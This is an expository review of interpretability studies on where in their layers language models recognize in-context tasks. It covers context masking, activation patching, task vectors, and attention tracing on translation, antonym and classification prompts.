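For the query "fast", with $s_1$ the antonym and $s_2$ a capital first letter, the answer is "Slow". The demonstrations show only inputs and final answers, so the model never sees "slow" written down as a halfway stage. A shortened prompt might run:

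```
good -> Bad
tall -> Short
fast ->
```

The benchmark has 15 such tasks of four kinds.

| Kind of task | Number | Example | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, then form | 5 | fast → Slow | Antonym, capitalize |
| Selection, then knowledge | 4 | artistic, captain, bring → creative | Pick the adjective, give a synonym |
| Selection, then form | 2 | spicy, cowardly, hoop → h | Pick the last item, give its first letter |
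| Knowledge, then translation | 4 | Cenepa River → Pérou | Name the country, translate into French |

Yang and colleagues ran layer-from context masking on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used 500 prompts per task, each with five demonstrations, and repeated everything with five random seeds. At every starting layer, they counted how often the model gave the full answer and how often it gave the result of only one step. If the task is to give the antonym of "fast" and capitalize it, the full answer is "Slow", and the one-step results are "slow" (antonym only) and "Fast" (capital letter only).

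Yang and colleagues found an intermediate stage between useless output and the full answer, "Slow", as the mask moves up. When the mask starts fairly early, the model often answers "slow" because it has picked up from the demonstrations that it should give an antonym, but not that it should capitalize it. When the mask starts later, the answer changes to "Slow". The intermediate stage should not appear if the model recognizes the whole task at once. On a graph, the curve for the one-step answer falls as the curve for the full answer rises, forming an X. The pattern recurs across the composite tasks and the four models.

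The crossing itself is less informative than it looks. A model gives one answer to each prompt, so every "Slow" leaves one fewer chance for a "slow", and the falling line doesn't mean that the model has lost the antonym. What counts is that the one-step answer appears at all, and which one it is. Let $P_\ell(\text{slow})$ be the share of prompts on which the model gives the uncapitalized antonym when the mask starts at layer $\ell$, and likewise for the other answers. Both "slow" and "Slow" show that the antonym step worked, while "Fast" and "Slow" show that the capitalization step worked:

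$$A(\ell) = P_\ell(\text{slow}) + P_\ell(\text{Slow}), \qquad U(\ell) = P_\ell(\text{Fast}) + P_\ell(\text{Slow})$$

The antonym step's success rate minus the capitalization step's is $P_\ell(\text{slow}) - P_\ell(\text{Fast})$. So in layers where the masked model outputs "slow" much more often than "Fast", the antonym step works more often than the capitalization step.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learns the rule for $s_1$ at an earlier layer than the rule for $s_2$. However, a lower-case word normally gets a lower-case antonym. Demonstrations with capitalized answers must overcome that default and, as with French in the translation curves, a weak preference for capitals would not show in the output. The translation tasks must likewise override English, and one task turns "France" into "paris", against the usual spelling of names. In nine of the 15 tasks, then, the second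 step is also the one that departs from what the model would write by default. The curves may record how long each rule takes to become strong enough to determine the output, which need not be the order in which the model first reads the rules.

Either way, in a range of layers the model has enough information for only part of the task. A single recognition point computed from the share of "Slow" answers would not show that range.

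### Whether the steps exist separately

To check whether the model represents each step in a form that works without the other, Yang and colleagues patched hidden states from two-step prompts into one-step prompts. They took the hidden state at the last token of 100 two-step prompts with demonstrations, averaged it at each layer, and copied the average into 500 prompts that contained a new query and no demonstrations. They then scored the model on one of the steps alone. Their measure compares the gain from patching with the gain from ordinary demonstrations of that step:

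$$\text{strength} = \frac{\max_{\ell} \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{demos}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{none}}$ is the accuracy with neither demonstrations nor patching. A strength of 0 means the patched state did not help, and 1 means it did as well as five demonstrations.

The average that Yang and colleagues report, 0.66, covers six representative tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging their scores for all 15 tasks gives 0.60 for that model, 0.57 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.53 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.48 for Mistral 7B. The individual scores are very uneven. States from the antonym-and-capitalize prompts have a strength of 0.92 for antonyms and 0.24 for capitalization in Llama 3.1 8B. In Mistral 7B the antonym figure is only 0.26. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores follow a pattern:

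| Tasks | Mean strength, first step | Mean strength, second step |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that start with knowledge | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Six that start with selection from a list | 0.31 | 0.98 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the imbalance reflects the type of step, or that the model's representation of the second step depends heavily on the result of the first.

The scores on the selection tasks have a simpler explanation. One of these tasks is to pick the last of three words and capitalize it. The test for capitalization gives the model a single word, which is also the last word in a list of one, so a hidden state that encoded the whole task as a single rule would pass perfectly. The score is 0.99, compared with 0.24 for the same step when the hidden state comes from antonym prompts. The near-perfect scores in the bottom row are therefore weak evidence that the model keeps the two steps apart.

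This objection doesn't apply to the antonym results. If the model applied the whole antonym-and-Spanish rule to "fast", it would answer in Spanish and fail a test of English antonyms, yet the strength there is 0.91. Something in the patched state conveys "antonym" without forcing "Spanish". However, the formula takes the best layer for each step separately, so the antonym score may come from a layer at which the Spanish component is still weak. That would agree well with the masking curves and suggest one task representation that grows more specific from layer to layer, rather than two separate, finished vectors. The scores for the later steps favour this reading. A state from landmark-to-country-to-French prompts has a strength of 0.02 for translating ordinary words into French.

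### The halfway answer

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the model carries out the steps of a task one after the other. They used early decoding, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate hidden states, and scored the halfway and final answers by the reciprocal of their rank among all tokens (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on), averaged over 500 prompts per task. When the task is to turn a country into its capital in lower case, the halfway answer (such as "Paris") scores highest in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the final answer ("paris") overtakes it a few layers later. They used no mask here, so cutting off the demonstrations can't have caused this order.

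Some two-step tasks leave no such trace. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) applied early decoding to a wider set of tasks, using ten demonstrations per prompt and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When the task was to give an antonym in Spanish, the English antonym appeared in the intermediate layers in nearly every case. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared, even though the model could produce both facts and answered correctly. In 82% of examples, the signal for the intermediate answer was either very weak or strong.

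Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the direct route was more common on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gives a vector close to the answer's. That relationship accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks. They acknowledge that early decoding can miss information the output layer doesn't use, but a second decoding method and an intervention on the hidden states gave consistent results. Masking the demonstrations on the film task could test whether the model treats film-to-birth-year as one relation. If it does, there should be little or no stage at which it answers with the director.

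Yang and colleagues warn that they chose tasks with clearly different steps, such as recalling a fact and then changing its form. They think this probably spreads the two learning points further apart than usual, and that the mask would separate similar steps less well. This seriously limits any claim about language models in general, since most real requests don't divide into a fact and a spelling rule. The models they tested also all have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The choice of tasks affects how common the pattern appears, but a few tasks with two recognition layers are enough to refute the idea that every task has one.

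### Constraints in an instruction

Yang and colleagues ran one experiment with more realistic prompts, taken from TRACE, a benchmark of complex instructions. Each prompt has a task description and a list of constraints, but no demonstrations. In one example, the user asks for an introduction to Beijing and requires that the answer be in JSON (a structured data format), contain only objective facts and use a particular character encoding. The researchers masked the constraints from a given layer onward and left the task description, in this case the request for an introduction to Beijing, readable at every layer.

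They compared three types of constraint (output format, tone and style, and inclusion of required content) on the 69 prompts that contain all three. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the answers, and DeepSeek-V3 scored how well each answer met each constraint on a scale from 0 to 10. The score for output format rose sharply when the mask started between layers 17 and 20, while the scores for tone and inclusion rose gradually.

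Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, based on the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025), which describes a long-context version with the same architecture. The jump for output format therefore falls at a relative depth of 0.61 to 0.71, close to StarCoder2's jump on code. Yang and colleagues take the different curves as evidence that the model learns different constraints at different depths.

The scoring may partly explain the shapes of the curves. An answer either is valid JSON or isn't, so a small change inside the model can move the score from one end of the scale to the other. Tone comes in degrees, and an answer about Beijing will sound fairly neutral whether or not the model has read a request for neutrality. Once the model has written an opening brace, the brace also prompts it to continue in JSON, much as the first French words help to keep a translation in French. For required content, however,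 the model may need to return to the exact wording of the constraint when it reaches the relevant sentence. If it needs that late access for some prompts and not others, the curve should be gradual. With 69 prompts and one model, the test can't distinguish these possibilities, but it does show that no single masking layer would affect the three constraints equally.

### One layer or several

Several later experiments block attention in related ways, and some find a single sharp boundary. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, gave Llama 3 8B sums of numbers below 1,000 and read the answer from one token. He removed all attention to the prompt in every layer from a starting layer to the top of the network. On sums that the model normally got right, accuracy fell to almost zero when he removed attention in layers 17 to 32, but stayed at 99.9% or above when he removed it only in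 layers 18 to 32.

Yan found the same boundary by patching. Copying the last token's hidden state from another sum had no effect up to layer 16, but from layer 17 on it replaced the answer every time. *All for One* (2025) cut the last token's attention one layer at a time while the same model did arithmetic, and found that layers 15 and 16 matter most. If those layers are numbered from zero, they are the 16th and 17th, which would match Yan's boundary. The task makes some difference even within arithmetic, because layer 13 also mattered for sums that begin with a subtraction.

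The arithmetic prompts contain no demonstrations, and the cut removes the numbers along with the instruction, so the boundary marks the point at which the model has finished with the whole prompt. This is possible because the answer is one token. In translation, each new word depends on the source sentence, and Llama 3.1 still needs the query long after it has finished with the examples. Images behave more like the query. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, a 2026 study of models that process pictures and text, dropped the image tokens from a chosen layer onward. It reports that models generally tolerate this in the last five layers, but that dropping the image earlier often causes substantial losses. Because an image carries the material for the answer, its late boundary doesn't measure how long the model takes to recognize the task.

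One result seems to count against separate depths for separate steps. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) patched single keywords in instructions to three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A prompt might list "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and ask for the value of "glyph". Replacing the hidden state of "glyph" with that of "fruit" at an early layer switched the answer from "sigma" to "orange". After a certain layer, the swap had no effect, so the model had already used the keyword's information. That layer varied with the task and the model, but it was about the same for two-step tasks as for single-step ones. They conclude that added complexity doesn't push it deeper.

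Their examples suggest why. In one, the model must take the value of a selected field and return its first letter, and they swap only the name of the field, which belongs to the first step. The model could read that name at the usual depth and read "first letter" several layers later, and the experiment would not detect the delay. Swapping "first" for "last" in the same prompt would detect it. The result fits the crossing curves of Yang and colleagues fairly well, since the antonym step shouldn't need more layers merely because a capital letter follows.

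A task can therefore have several recognition points, and the layer that a masking study reports is usually the latest of them, because such studies score the whole answer. An answer of "Slow" requires both the antonym and the capital, so the curve for the full answer can never rise above the curve for either part, and it reaches its ceiling only once the model has recognized the slower part. Layer 14 or 16 for translation in Llama 3.1 is best read as the latest recognition point. The signals for French and for sameness of meaning may become strong enough within a few layers of each other and so look like one event, whereas the antonym and the capital are far enough apart for a wrong answer to appear in between. If an instruction asks for JSON, a formal tone and a mention of the Forbidden City, one would expect at least one requirement to have a sharp boundary and others to have no clear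 boundary.

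## Swapping hidden states between prompts

Masking can show that the upper layers work without access to the demonstrations, but not where the model stores the information from them. Activation patching can test one candidate location at a time. The experimenter copies one token's hidden state from one run of the model into another and checks whether the model now performs the first run's task in the second run. If it does, that single vector was enough to specify the task.

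The method needs a source prompt and a target prompt. Let $h_i^{(\ell)}$ be the hidden state at position *i* after layer $\ell$. The model first runs on the source prompt, and the experimenter saves the state at a chosen position *s*. The model then runs on the target prompt as usual up to layer $\ell$, where the experimenter overwrites the state at position *t*:

$$h_t^{(\ell)}(\text{target}) \leftarrow h_s^{(\ell)}(\text{source})$$

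The layers above $\ell$ then run with the copied vector in place. Position *t* is usually the last token of the prompt, so no later token attends to it and the copied vector can affect only the next word the model predicts.

A poor score after patching is harder to interpret than a good one, because the vector may not encode the task or may encode it in a form that the upper layers can't combine with a new query. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that the model relies on that vector alone in an ordinary run, since other tokens may carry the same information.

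### One vector in place of the demonstrations

Early evidence that one vector can be enough came from Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. Their running example is a prompt that pairs foods with colours: "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". The model should answer "Yellow". They asked whether the computation behind that answer splits into two parts,

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

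where *T* is the model, *S* the demonstrations and *x* the query. The learning part $\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta$ without regard to the query. The application part *f* then applies $\theta$ to the query without going back to the demonstrations. Fitting a straight line to data works like this, since one can throw the data away once the slope is known. Nearest-neighbour methods don't, because they compare each new case with the stored examples. A model that answered "Corn" by comparing it with "Lime" at every layer would be closer to the second kind.

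An ordinary run blurs the two parts. The final arrow can attend to "Corn" while the model is still working out the task, and the upper layers can attend to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues removed both links by using two runs:

```
Source:  Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →
Target:  Corn →
```

"Plum" is a dummy query, which keeps "Corn" out of the vector. They took the hidden state of the final arrow in the source run after some layer and copied it onto the arrow in the target run at the same layer. (They also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy, but that performed poorly.)

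This test is stricter than layer-from context masking. With a mask starting at layer 14, "Corn" can still receive information from the demonstrations in layers 1 to 13. Here, the target prompt contains "Corn" but no demonstrations, so the model can get information from them only through the one copied vector.

Hendel and colleagues tested seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 tasks, all with one-token answers. The tasks ranged from giving the next letter of the alphabet to naming capitals and translating single words. On average, the patched models kept about 80 to 90% of their accuracy with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor a patch, accuracy was only 10 to 20%. A selection of the results for LLaMA 7B, the smallest of the three LLaMA models from Meta that they tested, shows how much the tasks differ:

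| Task | Query alone | Patched vector | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last item of a list | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Next letter | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| English to French | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Spanish to English | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Lower case to upper case | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| First item of a list | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mean of all 18 tasks | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The first-item task is weak evidence because the model nearly always repeats the first letter of a list anyway. The case-changing task gives this model's weakest result, although LLaMA 13B reaches 0.94 on it. On the next-letter task, the patched run does better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the demonstrations interfere slightly once the model has the rule.

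Having to override English doesn't consistently make a single patched vector less effective for translation. With Spanish and French pooled, the vector keeps 58% of normal accuracy out of English and 86% into English in the three Pythia models (an open series from the research group EleutherAI). In the three LLaMA models, the figures are 93% and 81%. The masking experiments might lead one to expect the Pythia result, since models needed to read the demonstrations for more layers when translating out of English. If the vector for French has to be stronger than the vector for English, the LLaMA models evidently fit that extra strength into a single hidden state.

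Hendel and colleagues also applied early decoding to the vectors. In LLaMA 13B, the vector for French to English decodes to tokens such as "English" and "translate", neither of which appears in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, it decodes only to stray letters and words like "and" and "the". Yet patching works about as well in Pythia, with an accuracy of 0.68 compared with 0.80 for ordinary prompts. The absence of task-related tokens therefore doesn't show that a vector lacks the task.

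### Why the patch fails when it comes too late

Hendel and colleagues tried the patch at every layer. Accuracy was low in the early layers, peaked at an intermediate layer and fell again towards the last layers. Accuracy rises for the same reason a masking curve does, because the arrow must attend to the demonstrations for some number of layers before its hidden state contains the task.

A masking curve has no fall at the top, and the reason is the query. By the upper layers of the source run, the arrow has taken in "Plum" as well as the task, so its hidden state favours "Purple". Copying it into the target run also erases whatever the arrow there had gathered about "Corn". The model would have to fetch "Corn" a second time, but the heads that do this may all lie below the patch. Let $L_{\text{task}}$ be the first layer at which the arrow's state contains the task, and $L_{\text{query}}$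 the first at which it contains the query. The patch should then work only for

$$L_{\text{task}} \le \ell < L_{\text{query}}$$

If the model finishes recognizing the task many layers before it starts reading the query, a researcher can extract a clean task vector from a wide range of layers. If it starts reading the query before it has finished recognizing the task, no layer yields a vector that contains the whole task and nothing from the query. Patching would then work badly at every layer, even though the model performed the task well in an ordinary run. The peak of the patching curve therefore depends on when the model reads the query, and only the rising side of the curve can be compared with a task recognition point.

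The three LLaMA models have 32, 40 and 60 layers, but accuracy peaks at a similar layer number in all of them. If that layer is near the middle of the 7B model, it is only about a quarter of the way up the 30B model. The claim that models recognize tasks "in the middle layers" might therefore hold for models of about 7 billion parameters, the size that most masking studies use, but fail for larger ones. Masking experiments on models with many more layers would test this.

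### When the vector and the demonstrations disagree

The target prompts so far contained no demonstrations. An ordinary prompt does, and the upper layers can attend to them. Hendel and colleagues tested whether the demonstrations or the patched vector determines the output when the two conflict. They kept demonstrations of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector of a different task. For instance, the demonstrations might turn "go" into "went", while the patched vector comes from a prompt that turns verbs into their "-ing" form.

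| Task in the demonstrations | Task in the patched vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no patch | Accuracy on the patched task, after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The vector mostly determines which task the model performs. This result goes beyond the plateau in the masking experiments because it suggests that the upper layers make little use of the demonstrations even when they can attend to them.

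The verb pair is the most convincing. The list pair is less convincing because models tend to give the first item even without demonstrations, with accuracy ranging from 0.30 in GPT-J, an older open model, to 0.96 in LLaMA 30B. A patch that only erased "last item" from the arrow would therefore score well in some models without carrying "first item". The demonstrations may also have had some influence, since the scores were 0.77 and 0.78, but these scores don't distinguish answers to the demonstrated task from other mistakes.

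The answer in each of these tasks is one token long. In a longer answer, each new token has its own hidden state, and the patch at the arrow reaches those tokens only through attention. The task state can fade and return from one token to the next, so the effect of one vector patched in at the start may not last for a whole sentence.

### Lemons, books and the order of events

Hendel and colleagues score each answer only as right or wrong, which gives one number per layer. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) uses a translation experiment whose errors reveal more. The source and target prompts differ in the word to translate, the input language and the output language, so the answer after patching shows which parts of the task were in the copied vector.

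Shortened to one demonstration each (the originals have five), a pair of prompts looks like this:

```
Source:  Deutsch: "Dorf" - Italiano: "villaggio"
         Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "

Target:  Français: "eau" - 中文: "水"
         Français: "citron" - 中文: "
```

The correct answer to the source prompt is "libro", Italian for "book", and the correct answer to the target prompt is "柠檬", Chinese for "lemon". Dumas and colleagues copied the hidden state of the last token, the opening quotation mark, from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time. They then recorded the probabilities of four answers, one for each concept in each language. For each answer, they added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all suitable words, including synonyms from a multilingual dictionary. They ran the test on 200 pairs of prompts in Llama 2 7B, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31.

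| Patched layer | Likely answer | Concept from | Language from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | Target | Target |
| 12–16 | limone (lemon, in Italian) | Target | Source |
| 17–31 | libro (book, in Italian) | Source | Source |

At layer 11 or below, the swap makes no difference, so the quotation mark has yet to pick up either the output language or the word. A patch at layer 12 replaces Chinese with Italian. The source's quotation mark doesn't contain "book" at that point, so the layers above fetch the word from the target prompt, find "citron" and produce the Italian for lemon. From about layer 16, the copied state contains "book" as well, and nothing of the target prompt's request survives. (Dumas and colleagues put this second boundary at layer 16 in one place and 17 in another, which probably reflects how gradual it is.)

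"Limone" is not the correct answer to either prompt, and the model can produce it only if it determines the language before it processes the word. The formula above also predicts a usable task vector between layers 12 and 16, after the task has arrived and before the query has. Counting layers from 1, the language arrives at the 13th layer and the concept at about the 17th, or 0.41 and 0.53 in relative depth. Sia and colleagues' masking curves for an older Llama of the same size levelled off at layer 14 for translation into English and 18 for translation into French. The two methods therefore identify similar layers, though the masking test used whole sentences and the patching test used single words.

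The label "Italiano:" comes immediately before the quotation mark, which weakens the comparison because Sia and colleagues found that language labels alone are enough to make Llama models translate. The switch at layer 12 may therefore mainly show when information from the label, rather than from the demonstrations, reaches the last token. Repeating the swap with "Q:" and "A:" as the labels would show when information about the language reaches the last token if only the demonstrations reveal it.

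### Before the language arrives

Dumas and colleagues tested whether the quotation mark is blank up to layer 11 by patching in states from source prompts with no sensible task.

In the mildest version, the source kept the layout of a translation prompt but used random words in random languages, with the neutral labels "A:" and "B:". Copying the hidden state of its last token had no effect up to layer 11, which confirms that details specific to French, Chinese or lemons arrive later. But when the source contained only "B:" and an opening quotation mark, patching began to reduce accuracy at layer 4. By that layer, the quotation mark in a normal prompt has evidently picked up something from the preceding lines that a lone quotation mark doesn't have.

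Dumas and colleagues think it is a signal that marks where the answer goes. Two further variants support this view. When the source used "@" in place of quotation marks, patching hurt performance in the earliest layers but hardly at all in layers 5 to 11, as though the model had by then converted both symbols into the same signal. When they shuffled the characters of the source so that no layout remained, the correct answer became very unlikely.

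The last token appears to pick up the format by about layer 5, the language by layer 12 and the word from layer 16. This fits poorly with Sia and colleagues' claim that the demonstrations have no influence on the model's choice of task during the first phase of the masking curve. In Llama 2 7B, the format of the earlier lines has an effect about eight layers before the language does. A masking curve can't show this effect, because the BLEU score stays near zero when the model has information about where the answer goes but not about which language to use.

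### Moving the word without the language

One of the four possible answers, "book" in Chinese, never came up in the first experiment. The hidden state of the prompt's last token doesn't contain the source's word without the source's language at any layer, so copying it can't produce that answer. Dumas and colleagues produced it by overwriting the hidden state of the last token of "citron" with that of the last token of "Buch", at some layer and every layer above it.

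If the overwriting starts at any layer from 0 to 15, the model outputs the Chinese for "book". If it starts at layer 16 or later, the model outputs the Chinese for "lemon", because the quotation mark's hidden state already contains the information from "citron" and later layers don't read the query again. This supports the explanation of why late patches fail. By the same logic, a task vector inserted after about layer 15 would come too late for the model to read the query and apply the task to it.

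The two patches together show that the word and the language travel separately. But a model could still store "Buch" as a German word and use a German-to-Chinese mapping to translate it. To rule that out, Dumas and colleagues suppose that the state of a word is the sum of a concept part and a language part, $z_C + z_{\text{lang}}$. Averaging the states for "book" over *k* languages then gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\text{lang}_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\text{lang}_i}$$

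Averaging hidden states over source prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages raised the probability of the right Chinese word. If concept and language were inseparable, this averaging would have blurred the concept and should have made translation worse, but the concept came through intact. Averaging over different sets of demonstrations for a single language pair produced no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages.

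Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, examined that improvement by repeating the averaging experiment on 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for European languages. They scored whole words instead of first tokens, because words such as "organ" and "organizer" can share a first token. Patching again matched or beat ordinary translation for most language pairs, but native speakers who read the outputs found that some of the gains were changes in behaviour. The French "avocat" means both avocado and attorney. The unpatched model translated it as the fruit, while patching in the averaged vector, which had lost that ambiguity, produced the expected "attorney". The unpatched model also copied the French "tour" into English unchanged, while the patched one wrote "tower". The averaged vector must still carry a usable concept to produce these outputs,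 so the main conclusion stands, but the higher score doesn't prove that translation improved.

Körner and colleagues also found that patching reliably brings in the new concept only up to about layer 14 of EuroLLM-1.7B. This is close to the layer 15 cut-off in Llama 2 7B, but EuroLLM-1.7B has fewer layers, so it continues reading the query to a greater relative depth.

### Other models and scripts

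Dumas and colleagues repeated the lemon-and-book swap on Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The order was the same, but the "limone" band was smaller in the last three. They take this as a hint that these models compute the language and the word in overlapping layers.

This matters more for the idea of a staged process than the tidy result in Llama 2 does. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the newest masking experiments, belongs to the same family as Llama 3 8B. If it also starts to read the query before it has finished identifying the language, there is no layer at which recognition ends and translation begins. The masking curve would look the same either way, because it depends only on when the model finishes using the demonstrations. A smaller band should also make it harder to extract a clean task vector, so the scores that Hendel and colleagues got from older models may overstate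 how well the method works.

The script of the input makes little difference. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) used the word-position patch on Google's Gemma 2 9B, with source words in Hindi and other Indian languages written once in the native script and once in Roman letters. The two versions gave almost identical curves across the layers, so the model evidently reaches the same concept from either spelling and passes it on at the same depth.

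The script of the output matters only in the top layers. When the model translated into Malayalam or Tamil, early decoding detected native-script tokens from layer 40 onward and Romanized ones a layer or two earlier. Early decoding detects a word once the hidden state points towards its spelling, which can be long after the model has chosen the language. Patching detects that choice in much lower layers because it tests whether the layers above can use the information, even if the output layer can't yet turn it into a word.

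### Relation before language

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, seem to contradict the order that Dumas and colleagues found. They had the model complete sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" from memory, with no demonstrations. Each sentence gives a subject (Paris) and a relation (is the capital of), and the model has to supply the object (France). Using only facts that the model got right, they patched the last token's hidden state from an English sentence into a sentence in another language.

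In an invented example of what they found, the source prompt is "The capital of France is" and the target prompt is the Spanish translation of "The official language of Austria is".

| Content of the copied state | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Neither relation nor language | alemán (German, in Spanish) |
| Relation only | Viena (Austria's capital, in Spanish) |
| Relation and language | Vienna (the same, in English) |
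| Relation, language and object | Paris |

In both decoder-only models tested, EuroLLM 9B and XGLM 7.5B, the last token first encodes the relation and adds the language in a separate, later stage. The model then applies the result to the subject, wherever the subject comes from, and retrieves the object. Both papers mention the disagreement over this order. Dumas and colleagues describe the order in factual recall as the opposite of theirs, in which the language comes first.

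The two orders are easier to reconcile than they seem, because each experiment compares language with something different. The translation test compares it with the concept, which comes from the query, while the factual test compares it with the relation, which is part of the task. Both of Dumas and colleagues' prompts ask for a translation, so their swap could not show when the model recognizes the relation "means the same as". The model may well recognize that relation before the language there too. Fierro and colleagues lean towards this reading, as they interpret the last token in the translation task as encoding the function of translating. If so, the full order would be relation, then language, then the content of the query.

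If so, the model recognizes the task in at least two stages, which agrees with the crossing curves for two-step tasks such as antonym-and-capitalize. Language and spelling both concern the form of the answer, and the model may generally determine form later than the relation. The evidence for translation is still indirect. A direct test would patch between a translation prompt and, say, an antonym prompt with a different output language, and look for a layer at which the patch changes the relation but not the language.

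### Tasks that one vector can't carry

A single clear example is nearly enough to identify the country-to-capital or English-to-French task. Identifying other rules requires comparing several examples. Suppose each input is a shape with a size and a colour, and large red shapes belong to group A and everything else to group B. The example "Large red circle → A" fits this rule, but it also fits "all circles are A" and "all red things are A".

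On categorization tasks of this kind, the Llama model performs worse with one vector patched into a prompt without demonstrations than with the demonstrations themselves. Information from each demonstration first moves to that demonstration's answer position (the token for "A" or "B") and forms a local vector there. In a knowledge task such as naming capitals, these local vectors converge in later layers into one overall task vector, the kind Hendel and colleagues extracted. In categorization they stay separate, so the rule remains distributed over several answer positions, and the model must use them together to label a new case.

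Setting the answer tokens at those positions to zero affects the two kinds of task differently. Accuracy on the knowledge task stays high until all of them are zeroed, because any remaining example still identifies the task. On the categorization task, accuracy declines gradually as more of them are zeroed, because each holds a part of the rule that the others lack.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes that one vector has this limit because it works like a single demonstration, distilled from all the ones in the prompt. Suppose the task is a linear rule $y = Wx$ that maps pairs of numbers to pairs of numbers. The matrix *W* has four unknown entries, and one demonstration supplies two equations, so even an ideal demonstration would leave half of the rule undetermined. To name a capital city or translate a word into French, the model only has to select a mapping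 it already has. The limit therefore roughly matches the distinction between recognizing a task and learning one, and patching one vector works best when the model only has to recognize the task.

A single task vector may fail on a wide range of tasks. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) objected that earlier studies relied on small benchmarks. They assembled 3,096 tasks with 30 input-output pairs each and concluded that one vector is not enough. Hendel and colleagues had already noted that they chose tasks where a single vector suffices and that harder tasks may need something more elaborate.

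A patch might fail because the copied vector was a poor choice, and another vector in the same place might have succeeded. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang et al., 2026) reports that vectors trained for the purpose perform better than vectors copied from a run. However, a trained vector shows what researchers can make the model do, and the question here is what the model does with demonstrations in an ordinary run. The paper also reports that the layers above an early patch mostly rotate the vector towards directions that favour the relevant answers, whereas a vector inserted late mainly changes in size. A task vector from the lower layers therefore relies on the later layers to turn it into an answer.

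The categorization result matters for masking because the answer positions lie inside the demonstrations, so masking the demonstrations also hides the local vectors. In translation, this does no harm once the later tokens have the task. In categorization, the model may need to compare the new case with several local vectors at once, which it can't do until it has identified the new case. The masking curve for such a task would probably level off much later than the curve for translation, perhaps close to the curve for masking the query.

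## Tracing attention between parts of the prompt

A task vector shows what has reached the last token of the prompt, but not how it got there. Information about the demonstrations reaches that token through a chain of attention links, which may run within a demonstration, from one demonstration to the next, or straight to the end of the prompt. Researchers trace the chain by breaking links between chosen positions and measuring how much the model's performance drops. These experiments show the route in more detail than layer-from context masking does, but most of them break a link in every layer at once, so they reveal less about which layers matter.

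### Labels as collecting points

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, gave an account of the route that later work has tested and amended. They studied classification prompts. With invented reviews, one of theirs would look like this:

```
Review: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: Positive
Review: Two hours of my life wasted. Sentiment: Negative
Review: I would watch it again. Sentiment:
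```

On their account, information from the preceding text collects at the words "Positive" and "Negative" in the lower layers. In the upper layers, the last token takes that information from the two labels and depends little on the reviews themselves.

The idea came from a saliency score, which estimates how much each attention weight matters to the result. For layer *l*,

$$I_l = \left|\sum_h A_{h,l} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

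where $A_{h,l}$ holds the attention weights of head *h*, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the task, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A weight scores high if it is large and a small change in it would change the loss a lot. In GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers, the links from text to labels scored high in the lower layers, and the links from labels to the last token dominated later on.

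To test the gathering step, Wang and colleagues stopped each label from attending to the tokens before it by setting those attention weights to zero, in either the first five layers or the last five. "Positive" stayed in the prompt, but in those layers it could receive no information from "A warm and funny film." They tested GPT2-XL and the larger GPT-J with 1,000 test inputs, one demonstration per class and five random seeds. The four datasets covered sentiment, question types, news topics and emotions.

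They measured loyalty instead of accuracy, meaning how often the model gives the same label as it does without the block, and how far its five likeliest next words overlap with the original five. This was sensible because GPT2-XL averaged only 51.9% accuracy on these tasks and scored 15.4% on the four-class emotion task. Blocking the first five layers changed the output far more than anything else they tried. Blocking the last five layers or isolating randomly chosen other words had almost no effect. Extending the block to more of the upper layers made no difference. In one news example with the early block, the model still ranked "World" highest among the labels. But its five likeliest next words, which had been "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human", now included a line break, "The" and "Google", so it had apparently lost the information that a topic should come next.

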